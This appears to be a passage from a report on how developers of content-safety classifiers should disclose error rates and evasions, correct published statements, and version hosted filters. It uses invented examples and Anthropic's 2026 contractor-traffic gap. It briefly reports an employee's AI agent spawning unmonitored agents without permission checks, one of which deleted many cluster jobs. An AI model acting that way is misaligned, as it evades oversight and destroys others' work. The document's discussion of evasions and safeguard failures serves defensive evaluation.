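Suppose the invented classifier has two settings. Setting A, with a threshold of 0.5, misses 5 percent of policy-breaking messages and flags 1 percent of permitted ones. Setting B, with a threshold of 0.2, misses 2 percent and flags 4 percent. Which is better depends on the base rate, *p*, and on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The price of using B is

extra false alarms per miss avoided = (rise in false alarm rate × (1 − *p*)) / (fall in miss rate × *p*).

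For a service with a million messages a day, this gives:

| Base rate | Misses avoided by B | Extra false alarms | Extra false alarms per miss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 | 29,970 | 999 |
| 1% | 300 | 29,700 | 99 |
| 5% | 1,500 | 28,500 | 19 |

B causes almost the same number of extra false alarms in every row, but it prevents 50 times as many misses at the highest base rate as at the lowest. An operator can therefore use B only where harm is concentrated. If 5 percent of the messages from recently reported accounts break the policy, it might be worth using B for those accounts and A for all others. The operator should first check that the error rates are similar in both groups.

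These estimates of false alarms per avoided miss are less exact than they look. If the developer tested both settings on the same 1,000 policy-breaking items, B caught 30 that A missed. The 95 percent interval for that difference is 2.1 to 4.3 percentage points, so at a base rate of 0.1 percent there could be anywhere from about 700 to 1,400 false alarms per avoided miss.

A children's service might have 100,000 messages a day and a base rate of 0.1 percent. B would prevent three misses a day and add 2,997 false alarms. If moderators spend 20 seconds on each flagged message, that is almost 17 more hours of work a day, or about five and a half hours per miss avoided. The operator might readily accept the extra work to stop someone encouraging a child to harm themselves, but might not accept it to stop fraud if children can't send money through the service. It would then use B for self-harm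 and A for fraud, which is possible only if the classifier gives a separate score for each category.

Suppose a security firm's analysts send 10,000 requests a day about malware and break-ins, and one of them breaks the policy. The analysts' ordinary work looks harmful, so the usual false alarm rates of 1 and 4 percent don't apply. If the classifier flags 18 percent of their harmless messages at A and 38 percent at B, B would block about 2,000 more legitimate requests a day and prevent one miss a month, so the firm would reject it. Even A would block 1,800 requests a day, so the firm might only log what the classifier flags, or look for another product. Logging is an option because the firm knows who its analysts are and can question them afterwards.

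Both operators know their own traffic, and how much each kind of error harms them, better than the developer does. They need the developer to report both error rates at several thresholds, with misses broken down by category and false alarms by the category that triggered them. The security firm also needs a false alarm rate for harmless messages that look harmful. An operator that doesn't know its base rate can still work out the base rate at which the better choice changes. If it considers one miss as bad as 200 false alarms, B is better whenever more than about 0.5 percent of its messages break the policy.

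### Adding a second filter

Instead of changing the threshold, an operator can add another filter and block any message that either one flags. The operator can't calculate the pair's miss rate from the two separate miss rates alone, because it also depends on how often both filters miss the same message. If each filter misses 5 percent of harmful messages, the pair could miss anywhere from none, if the filters never miss the same message, to 5 percent, if they miss exactly the same ones. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.25 percent, which is correct only if the filters' errors are independent.

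Errors are unlikely to be independent, because some messages are hard for any filter. Suppose 90 percent of harmful messages are plain and each filter misses 1 percent of them. The other 10 percent use a disguise, and each filter misses 41 percent of those. Each filter then misses 5 percent overall:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05.

Even if the filters' errors are independent among the plain messages and among the disguised ones, the pair misses

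0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 percent. That is nearly seven times the figure from simple multiplication. With 1,000 harmful messages a day, about 17 would get through instead of 2 or 3. If attackers all adopted the disguise, the pair would miss about 17 percent of their messages.

A second filter can also increase false alarms. If each filter flags 1 percent of permitted messages, the pair flags between 1 and 2 percent. In the worst case, the second filter misses everything the first one misses and doubles the false alarms.

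Two filters can share weaknesses if their developers started from the same model, trained on the same public data, or used the same larger model to label that data. They can also fail together if, for example, both read only the start of a long message or both run only on a route that streamed answers don't take. A developer should therefore disclose the model its classifier is based on and where the training labels came from, as Chae and colleagues propose for general models. It should also list the conditions under which the classifier doesn't run.

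The most useful evidence is a test of several filters on the same items. If a classifier misses 5 percent of harmful items and a second filter catches two thirds of those misses, the pair misses about 1.7 percent. The developer should report the share of misses that the second filter catches by category and by class of evasion, because a second filter might help with hate speech and do nothing for disguised fraud. The developer can't test every possible second filter, but it can give customers the missed items in confidence. Customers then need to run only those items through their own second filter, which is much less work than building a new test set.

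A safeguard that doesn't read the text is likely to have different weaknesses. AISI distinguishes between safeguards that prevent harmful use by people with access to a system and safeguards that prevent dangerous people from getting access. Anthropic uses both. Its offline classifiers can do better than its real-time ones because they have more time and computing power, but they could still misclassify the same disguised text. Vetting users and Anthropic's use of outside firms to watch forums and black markets for new jailbreaks don't depend on the wording of users' messages.

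### A complete statement

This statement describes version 3.3 of the invented classifier, which came out after the developer had partly fixed the fraud evasion:

> **Limitations of version 3.3**
>
> 7 September 2026, policy version 7, default threshold 0.5
>
> **Most serious limits**
>
> - This classifier is not enough on its own where users can send money, because it misses about one in twelve fraud messages.
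> - We have tested it only in English. It also scores other languages, but we do not know how reliable those scores are.
> - It flags nearly one in five harmless messages that quote or discuss abuse. Support groups, newsrooms and security teams can expect many false alarms.
>
> **Scope**
>
> The classifier covers threats, hate speech, encouragement of self-harm, and fraud. It does not cover sexual content, grooming, images or audio. It reads each message with the nine turns before it, up to 4,000 characters in total, and returns an error for anything longer.
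>
> **Error rates, with 95 percent intervals**
>
> | Test items | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
> |---|---|---|
> | Threats missed (of 300) | 0% (at most 1.0%) | 0% (at most 1.0%) |
> | Hate speech missed (of 300) | 4.0% (2.3–6.9%) | 2.0% (0.9–4.3%) |
> | Encouragement of self-harm missed (of 200) | 5.0% (2.7–9.0%) | 2.0% (0.8–5.0%) |
> | Fraud missed (of 200) | 8.0% (5.0–12.6%) | 3.5% (1.7–7.0%) |
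> | Ordinary permitted messages flagged (of 10,000) | 1.2% (1.0–1.4%) | 4.3% (3.9–4.7%) |
> | Permitted messages quoting or discussing abuse flagged (of 500) | 18.0% (14.9–21.6%) | 38.0% (33.9–42.3%) |
>
> **Known weaknesses**
>
> | Condition | Consequence | Evidence | What you can do |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | Fraud in disguised wording | About one in eleven messages passes | 9 of 100 passed (4.8–16.2%), with one attempt each | Review payment requests from new accounts, whatever their score |
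> | Persistent attackers | Some messages will get through | In 240 hours, twelve testers got 31 messages through but found no technique that worked on more than half of 20 requests | Suspend accounts after repeated flags, once a person has checked them |
> | Languages other than English | Unknown | None | Test each language yourself, or use a filter whose developer has tested it |
> | A second filter built on the same base model | The two may miss the same messages | One such filter caught only 14 of the 38 messages ours missed | Ask us for the 38 messages and try your own second filter on them |
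>
> **Not tested**
>
> We have also not tested conversations of more than ten turns, transcribed speech, messages that mix languages, or automated attacks.

The untested languages rank second, although the developer has no miss rate for them, because an operator could turn the classifier on for Polish users, see scores arriving as usual, and have no reason to suspect a problem. Threats appear only in the table of error rates because the classifier missed none and an operator has nothing urgent to do about them.

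The statement leaves out how the developer collected and labelled the items. Those details belong in the attached test report, along with results at other thresholds. The statement also leaves out the wording of the disguise, as the evasion record does.

### A poor statement of the same results

A less careful developer could have described version 3.3 like this:

> Our classifier is 98.6 percent accurate and accepts text in more than 50 languages. It may occasionally miss harmful content or flag harmless content, and it may be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Experts found no universal bypass in extensive testing. Customers should test the classifier for their own use and take appropriate precautions.

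None of this need be false. On the 1,000 harmful and 10,000 ordinary messages in the test, the classifier labelled 98.6 percent correctly at the default threshold. But an operator who has read it still can't make these decisions:

| Wording | Decision it doesn't support |
|---|---|
| "98.6 percent accurate" | Which threshold to choose, and whether fraud needs another safeguard. A filter that never flagged anything would have scored 90.9 percent on the same test. |
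| "accepts text in more than 50 languages" | Whether to switch the classifier on for users who write in Polish |
| "may occasionally miss harmful content or flag harmless content" | How many moderators to employ, and whether a support group can use the classifier at all |
| "may be susceptible to adversarial attacks" | Which messages a person should review |
| "no universal bypass" | Whether it is safe to drop existing checks |
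| "take appropriate precautions" | Which precautions to take, and what to test first |

A developer can catch many uninformative limitation statements by putting a competitor's name into each sentence. If the sentence is still true, the operator probably learns nothing from it about this classifier. Many published warnings would fail this test. Rao and colleagues found that only 14 percent of some 450,000 model cards on Hugging Face mentioned risks, and that 96 percent of those had text identical to text in a core set of 2,672 cards.

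### Objections to long and frank statements

Critics of mandatory disclosure argue that people rarely benefit from nutrition labels and privacy notices, and that long disclosures crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that those disclosures are for consumers, while model cards are for people with more technical knowledge. The interviews by Gao and colleagues weaken that reply, because few of the technically capable people they interviewed described studying a model's risks before using it. Chae and colleagues accept that too many items can overwhelm a reader, although their template is several pages long.

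A one-page statement that puts the worst limits first should help, but it won't reach operators who never open it. The developer can reach some of them by having the product show a limit when it applies. For example, version 3.3 could return a warning with every score for a message that isn't in English, and the setup screen could ask whether users can send money.

The worry that frank statements invite attack is more serious for some limits than for others. A fraudster who reads that the classifier misses 8 percent of fraud messages learns little of use, because the figure doesn't show which messages pass. But anyone who writes Hindi can use the statement that it "misses most hate speech in Hindi". Those people would probably discover the gap anyway by posting. The operator may not, because it sees only that Hindi messages produce few flags. Publishing a limit like this will therefore usually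 help the operator more than the attacker. If a miss could help someone build a weapon, the developer can give customers the details in confidence, for the same reasons as with evasion records. Anthropic redacted information that could help attackers from its published safeguards report, but still disclosed where protection was weaker.

A developer that discloses more than its competitors may well also lose some customers, though no study has established how many. Readers in the RiskRAG study lost confidence after reading about risks, and a buyer who sees an 8 percent miss rate may prefer a rival that doesn't publish one. There is a little evidence in the other direction, since downloads rose when Liang and colleagues improved some models' cards. But those cards didn't focus on failures, and people download models from Hugging Face without paying.

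Shared tests of the kind GovAI recommends would reduce the penalty because every developer would report comparable figures. Until such tests exist, buyers can ask each vendor to fill in the same table of error rates and treat an empty cell as a reason for doubt. Microsoft's filter, which has no published miss rates, did worse than Llama Guard 4 in all six subject areas compared earlier, partly because its scope is narrower.

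## Correcting and updating the statement after release

The error rates in a limitation statement come from one version of a classifier, tested under one policy on the content that people were writing at the time. All of these can change after release, and the operator may not notice because the classifier still returns scores.

### What should trigger a retest

| Change | What goes out of date | What to retest |
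|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the classifier, which gives it new weights | Every error rate and evasion result | Everything, with the old and new versions on the same items |
| Someone moves the threshold | Both error rates, and how often each evasion works | Nothing, if the tester kept the scores and can recount them |
| Someone changes the policy | The labels on the test items | The affected categories, after people have relabelled them |
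| Someone finds a new evasion | The list of known evasions | The new disguise, on every category of harm |
| The operator's traffic changes | The operator's estimates of daily misses and false alarms | A labelled sample of the new traffic |

Operators cause some of these changes themselves, for example by opening their product in another country or letting users send payments. The developer won't hear about these changes, so the statement should list the ones after which operators should run their own new tests.

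Some changes have no obvious starting date. Slang changes gradually, and an evasion can spread for months before anyone reports it, so a developer should also retest on a fixed schedule. Every three months would be reasonable for a classifier that faces determined attackers.

The classifier can also stop running on part of the traffic. To detect this, the operator can count flags separately for each route through its product. If a route normally produces ten flags a day, a day with none would happen by chance about once in 22,000 days. On quieter routes, the operator can send a harmless test message that the classifier always flags, and raise an alarm if no flag appears.

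### Versions and dates on hosted classifiers

A downloaded classifier keeps the same weights until its operator installs new ones, but a hosted classifier can change from one day to the next, as Perspective did when Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers. Two operators who read the same miss rate a month apart may be using different versions of a hosted classifier, and neither can tell whether the figure applies to the version it is using.

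Every figure for a hosted classifier needs the classifier version, the policy version, the threshold and the test date. The publication date isn't enough. For example, Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, but the report covers events only up to 15 July. The developer should also state when it will withdraw each version, so operators have time to test the next one.

Operators can check for unannounced changes by scoring the same private set of 200 messages every week. If the service normally gives identical scores to identical text, any difference shows that something has changed. If its scores vary a little from run to run, operators first have to measure that variation. Scores are more useful here than labels, because a retrained classifier may leave all 200 labels unchanged while moving several scores close to the threshold.

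### Anthropic's contractor traffic

Anthropic's classifiers for biological risk failed to run on one large part of its traffic for eleven months. The company disclosed this in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which also corrected a risk rating from February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives a detailed account.

Anthropic began using these classifiers in May 2025 but did not run them on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even individuals or small groups with limited resources who wanted a chemical or biological weapon.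 Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 one of the vendors could probably have hired such a person, and that a red-teaming job would have given them the access they needed.

The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewers therefore received no alerts from these platforms, just as if nobody had asked about weapons. Anthropic could have found the gap by comparing the number of exchanges on each platform with the number of classifier results.

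The first edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of the company's models helping someone produce known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed included real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users exempt from them. When Anthropic introduced these safeguards in May 2025, it said the vetting covered an organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security.

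That may well have been accurate for the customers Anthropic had deliberately exempted. But while people were reading the February report, tens of thousands of contractors also had an exemption that nobody had intended, and Anthropic had vetted none of them for it. According to the August report, the earlier one "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The bug bounties and red-teaming cited in February couldn't have revealed the problem unless someone had tested those platforms. A developer should compile its list of exemptions from the settings of the running system, since its written policy shows only the exemptions it meant to grant.

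Anthropic later prompted one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to look for harmful biological content in every message people had sent through the platforms during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from contractors whose job was to try to make the models misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen contractor transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of the conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

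The review is reassuring about ordinary contractors, but its result depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could estimate this by planting known dangerous conversations among the transcripts and counting how many Sonnet 5 flagged. Sonnet 5 checked what people had typed. If it didn't also see the answers, it may have missed conversations in which only the answer was clearly dangerous. OpenAI's biology monitor caught more harmful conversations when it checked answers as well as prompts.

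The red-teaming transcripts are a bigger concern. Anthropic had identified a red-teaming job as a way in for someone with bad intentions, yet staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. Finding nothing concerning in 30 is compatible with as many as 34 concerning transcripts among the 378, by the 5 percent convention used for clean results. Even reading all of them might not settle the matter, because a red-teamer's request for weapons advice can look exactly like an attacker's.

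Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, summarises the reasoning as being that substantial help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi objects to this general assumption because someone held up by a single problem might need only one good answer. A few of the conversations could also have been long, even if most were short.

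In its August report, Anthropic rates the February risk as low instead of very low. This corrects the company's judgement of a period that had already passed. The report also raises the rating for misalignment, the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions, from very low to low, but for this change Anthropic cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests and did not revise the earlier rating. A reader who saw only the labels could easily confuse the two changes, so a change log should distinguish "the risk has risen" from "our earlier assessment was wrong".

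The labels also have no strict definitions, as thezvi notes about the misalignment rating. Readers can tell that Anthropic's assessment got worse, but not whether the risk was twice or ten times what they had been told in February. Operators would have the same trouble if a classifier's developer revised the reported miss rate from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic also admitted that finding this gap made it think it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about. Other parts of the report support this. Filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of training data were misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed. Separately, an employee's AI agent started other agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring, and staff found out only after one of them deleted many jobs on a computing cluster. Later in August, Anthropic's *Improving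 our alignment and security efforts* announced work on controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

In April 2026, Anthropic learned of a related failure from an outside tip: a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no blocking biology classifiers in place. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

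In both failures, people could have obtained forbidden answers without fooling a classifier. An operator investigating a suspected evasion should therefore first check whether the log contains a classifier result for the request.

No outside body has checked Anthropic's account of the contractor traffic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of the Risk Reports but has not done so. Still, Anthropic disclosed a failure that outsiders would have struggled to find, partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gap. The Next Web reports that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

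### Announcing a change to Fable 5's biology classifiers

A week before the August Risk Report, Anthropic announced a deliberate change to the classifiers that protect Fable 5. At launch, they had blocked almost all biology queries, which let the company release the model weeks or months sooner. Anthropic then rewrote the rules that define forbidden biology content, describing harmless uses in more detail, and asked internal and external experts for comments. It produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier.

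The announcement is useful to operators who want to know which requests will now work, because it names the subjects with fewer blocks and those that remain closed. Its main figure is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports about 85 percent fewer biology "fallbacks", meaning requests rerouted to a weaker model. Fallbacks include correct flags as well as false alarms, so the figure isn't a false alarm rate. Suppose the old classifier rerouted 10,000 requests a day, of which 100 were harmful. Both of these outcomes would reduce fallbacks by 85 percent:

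| | Harmless requests rerouted | Harmful requests rerouted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| New classifier, no added misses | 1,400 | 100 | 1,500 |
| New classifier, half the harmful requests missed | 1,450 | 50 | 1,500 |

We can't tell from the total which of these happened, because harmful requests are such a small part of it. Anthropic gave only a general assurance about misses. It didn't report a miss rate for either version, the number of test items, or any results for evasions. It warned that some false alarms would remain, but gave no similar warning about misses. A classifier that blocks nearly everything misses very little, so narrowing it is far more likely to add misses than to remove them.

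If new rules allow a request that the old rules forbade, letting it through no longer counts as a miss. A developer could therefore report an unchanged miss rate while the classifier lets through more of what it used to block. To avoid this, testers should label the same items under both sets of rules, then report separately how many items the developer decided to allow and how many the classifier missed. The developer can publish these counts even if the items themselves are too dangerous to publish.

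### Comparing two versions

Testing two versions on the same items also shows changes that their miss rates hide. Suppose an old version catches 950 of 1,000 harmful messages and a new one catches 955. The miss rate has fallen from 5.0 to 4.5 percent. But the new version misses 20 messages that the old one caught:

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 930 | 20 | 950 |
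| Old version misses | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 955 | 45 | 1,000 |

The two versions classify 45 messages differently; the new version is right on 25 of them and the old version on 20. If neither were better overall, chance would produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time. The 95 percent interval for the change in miss rate runs from an increase of 0.8 percentage points to a decrease of 1.8, so the developer has no good evidence of an improvement.

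The results may still matter a great deal to particular operators. With invented figures, the breakdown might be:

| Category | Items | Old misses | Newly caught | Newly missed | New misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 300 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Hate speech | 300 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Encouraging self-harm | 200 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 22 |
| Fraud | 200 | 20 | 15 | 1 | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 25 | 20 | 45 |

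The miss rate for fraud has fallen from 10 to 3 percent, while the rate for self-harm has risen from 4 to 11 percent. A split as uneven as the 15 to 1 for self-harm would occur by chance in only about one in 2,000 tests. A payment service should probably upgrade, and a support forum for teenagers should keep the old version if it can.

An operator that has built other safeguards around the old version's misses also needs to know about the new ones. It may have written a blocklist for the messages that used to get through, or added a second filter that caught most of them. Those safeguards weren't designed for the 20 messages that the new version has started to miss. If the developer reports only the 25 messages newly caught, or only the net gain of 5, the operator won't know that it needs to check whether its safeguards still work.

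Two precautions make the comparison more trustworthy. If the classifier doesn't always give the same answer to the same message, the tester should run the old version twice and count how often it disagrees with itself. And if the developer trained the new version on the old version's misses, it needs fresh items, as with any test of a fix. An entry in the change log could then read:

> We tested versions 1.9 and 2.0 on 14 September 2026 on the same new messages, under policy version 4 and at a threshold of 0.5. Misses fell from 50 to 45 of 1,000 harmful messages, which could be due to chance. Version 2.0 caught 25 messages that 1.9 missed, including 15 about fraud, but missed 20 that 1.9 caught, including 15 that encourage self-harm. The miss rate for messages encouraging self-harm rose from 4 to 11 percent. On 10,000 ordinary permitted messages, false alarms fell from 100 to 96, with 34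 disappearing and 30 new ones appearing. If self-harm is a serious risk in your product, we recommend staying on version 1.9, which will remain available until 31 March 2027.

### Reports from operators

Operators see misses that no test set contains, so a developer needs a way to receive reports of them. Microsoft asks customers of Azure AI Content Safety to check the case and try their own remedies first. If these fail, the customer sends the support team a description of the content, the context of the post, an explanation of why the result was wrong, any adjustments already tried, and screenshots or logs. For a false alarm, the customer also includes the reason the content was flagged.

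This order spares support staff disputes about the policy, but it also keeps useful information from Microsoft. If a customer blocks a new term of abuse with its own blocklist, the procedure gives it no reason to report the miss, and every other customer remains exposed. A better procedure would ask customers to report every confirmed miss, including those they have already dealt with.

Microsoft's list should also include the time of the request, the service version and the severity level returned. A log may contain these, but a screenshot often won't. Without them, staff can't easily tell whether the classifier misclassified the message, the customer set a threshold that allowed it, or the classifier never ran. It would also help to know how many similar messages the operator has found.

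The developer should acknowledge each report and tell the sender whether it considers the case a miss, a gap in scope or correct behaviour under the policy. Even a few reports can trigger a retest. If three unrelated operators report similar messages within a month, for example, the developer could write 100 new messages of that kind and measure how many get through.

### What a correction notice should include

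When a published statement turns out to be wrong, operators need to know what they may have relied on. A correction notice should give the old claim beside the corrected one, the versions and dates affected, how the mistake came to light, what operators should do and what the developer still doesn't know. The developer should send it to every operator, because few will reread a document they have already used to make a decision. The developer should also put a link to the notice at the top of the old statement, for anyone who finds the statement first.

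The old text should stay available. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed another section of Anthropic's February report, it published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report. Each includes an appendix on how the two differ, so readers can see which opinions METR formed about the original text and which depend on the changes.

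For the invented classifier whose limitation statement is dated 7 September, a notice might read:

> **Correction to the limitations of version 3.3, 22 September 2026.** We wrote that the classifier returns an error for any input longer than 4,000 characters. This was wrong for our batch interface, which scored the first 4,000 characters, ignored the rest and returned no error. The fault affected versions 3.2 and 3.3 from 2 June to 19 September 2026. An operator reported it after a threat at the end of a long message received a score of 0.02. We have fixed the interface, and 50 long test messages now all return an error. Our published error rates have not changed, because none of the messages we used to calculate them exceeded the limit. We recommend that anyone who used the batch interface during this period split inputs longer than 4,000 characters into shorter pieces and scan them again.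 We do not keep customers' messages, so we cannot tell how many harmful ones got through. We are checking our other interfaces for the same fault and will publish the result by 20 October.

The developer in this example published the notice three days after the fix, before it had finished checking its other interfaces. Waiting for a complete investigation would have left operators unaware of messages they could already rescan. Anthropic's contractor gap ended in April 2026, and Anthropic published an account of it in August. Customers had nothing to rescan because the gap did not affect their traffic, but for those four months readers of the February report still found a rating of "very low".
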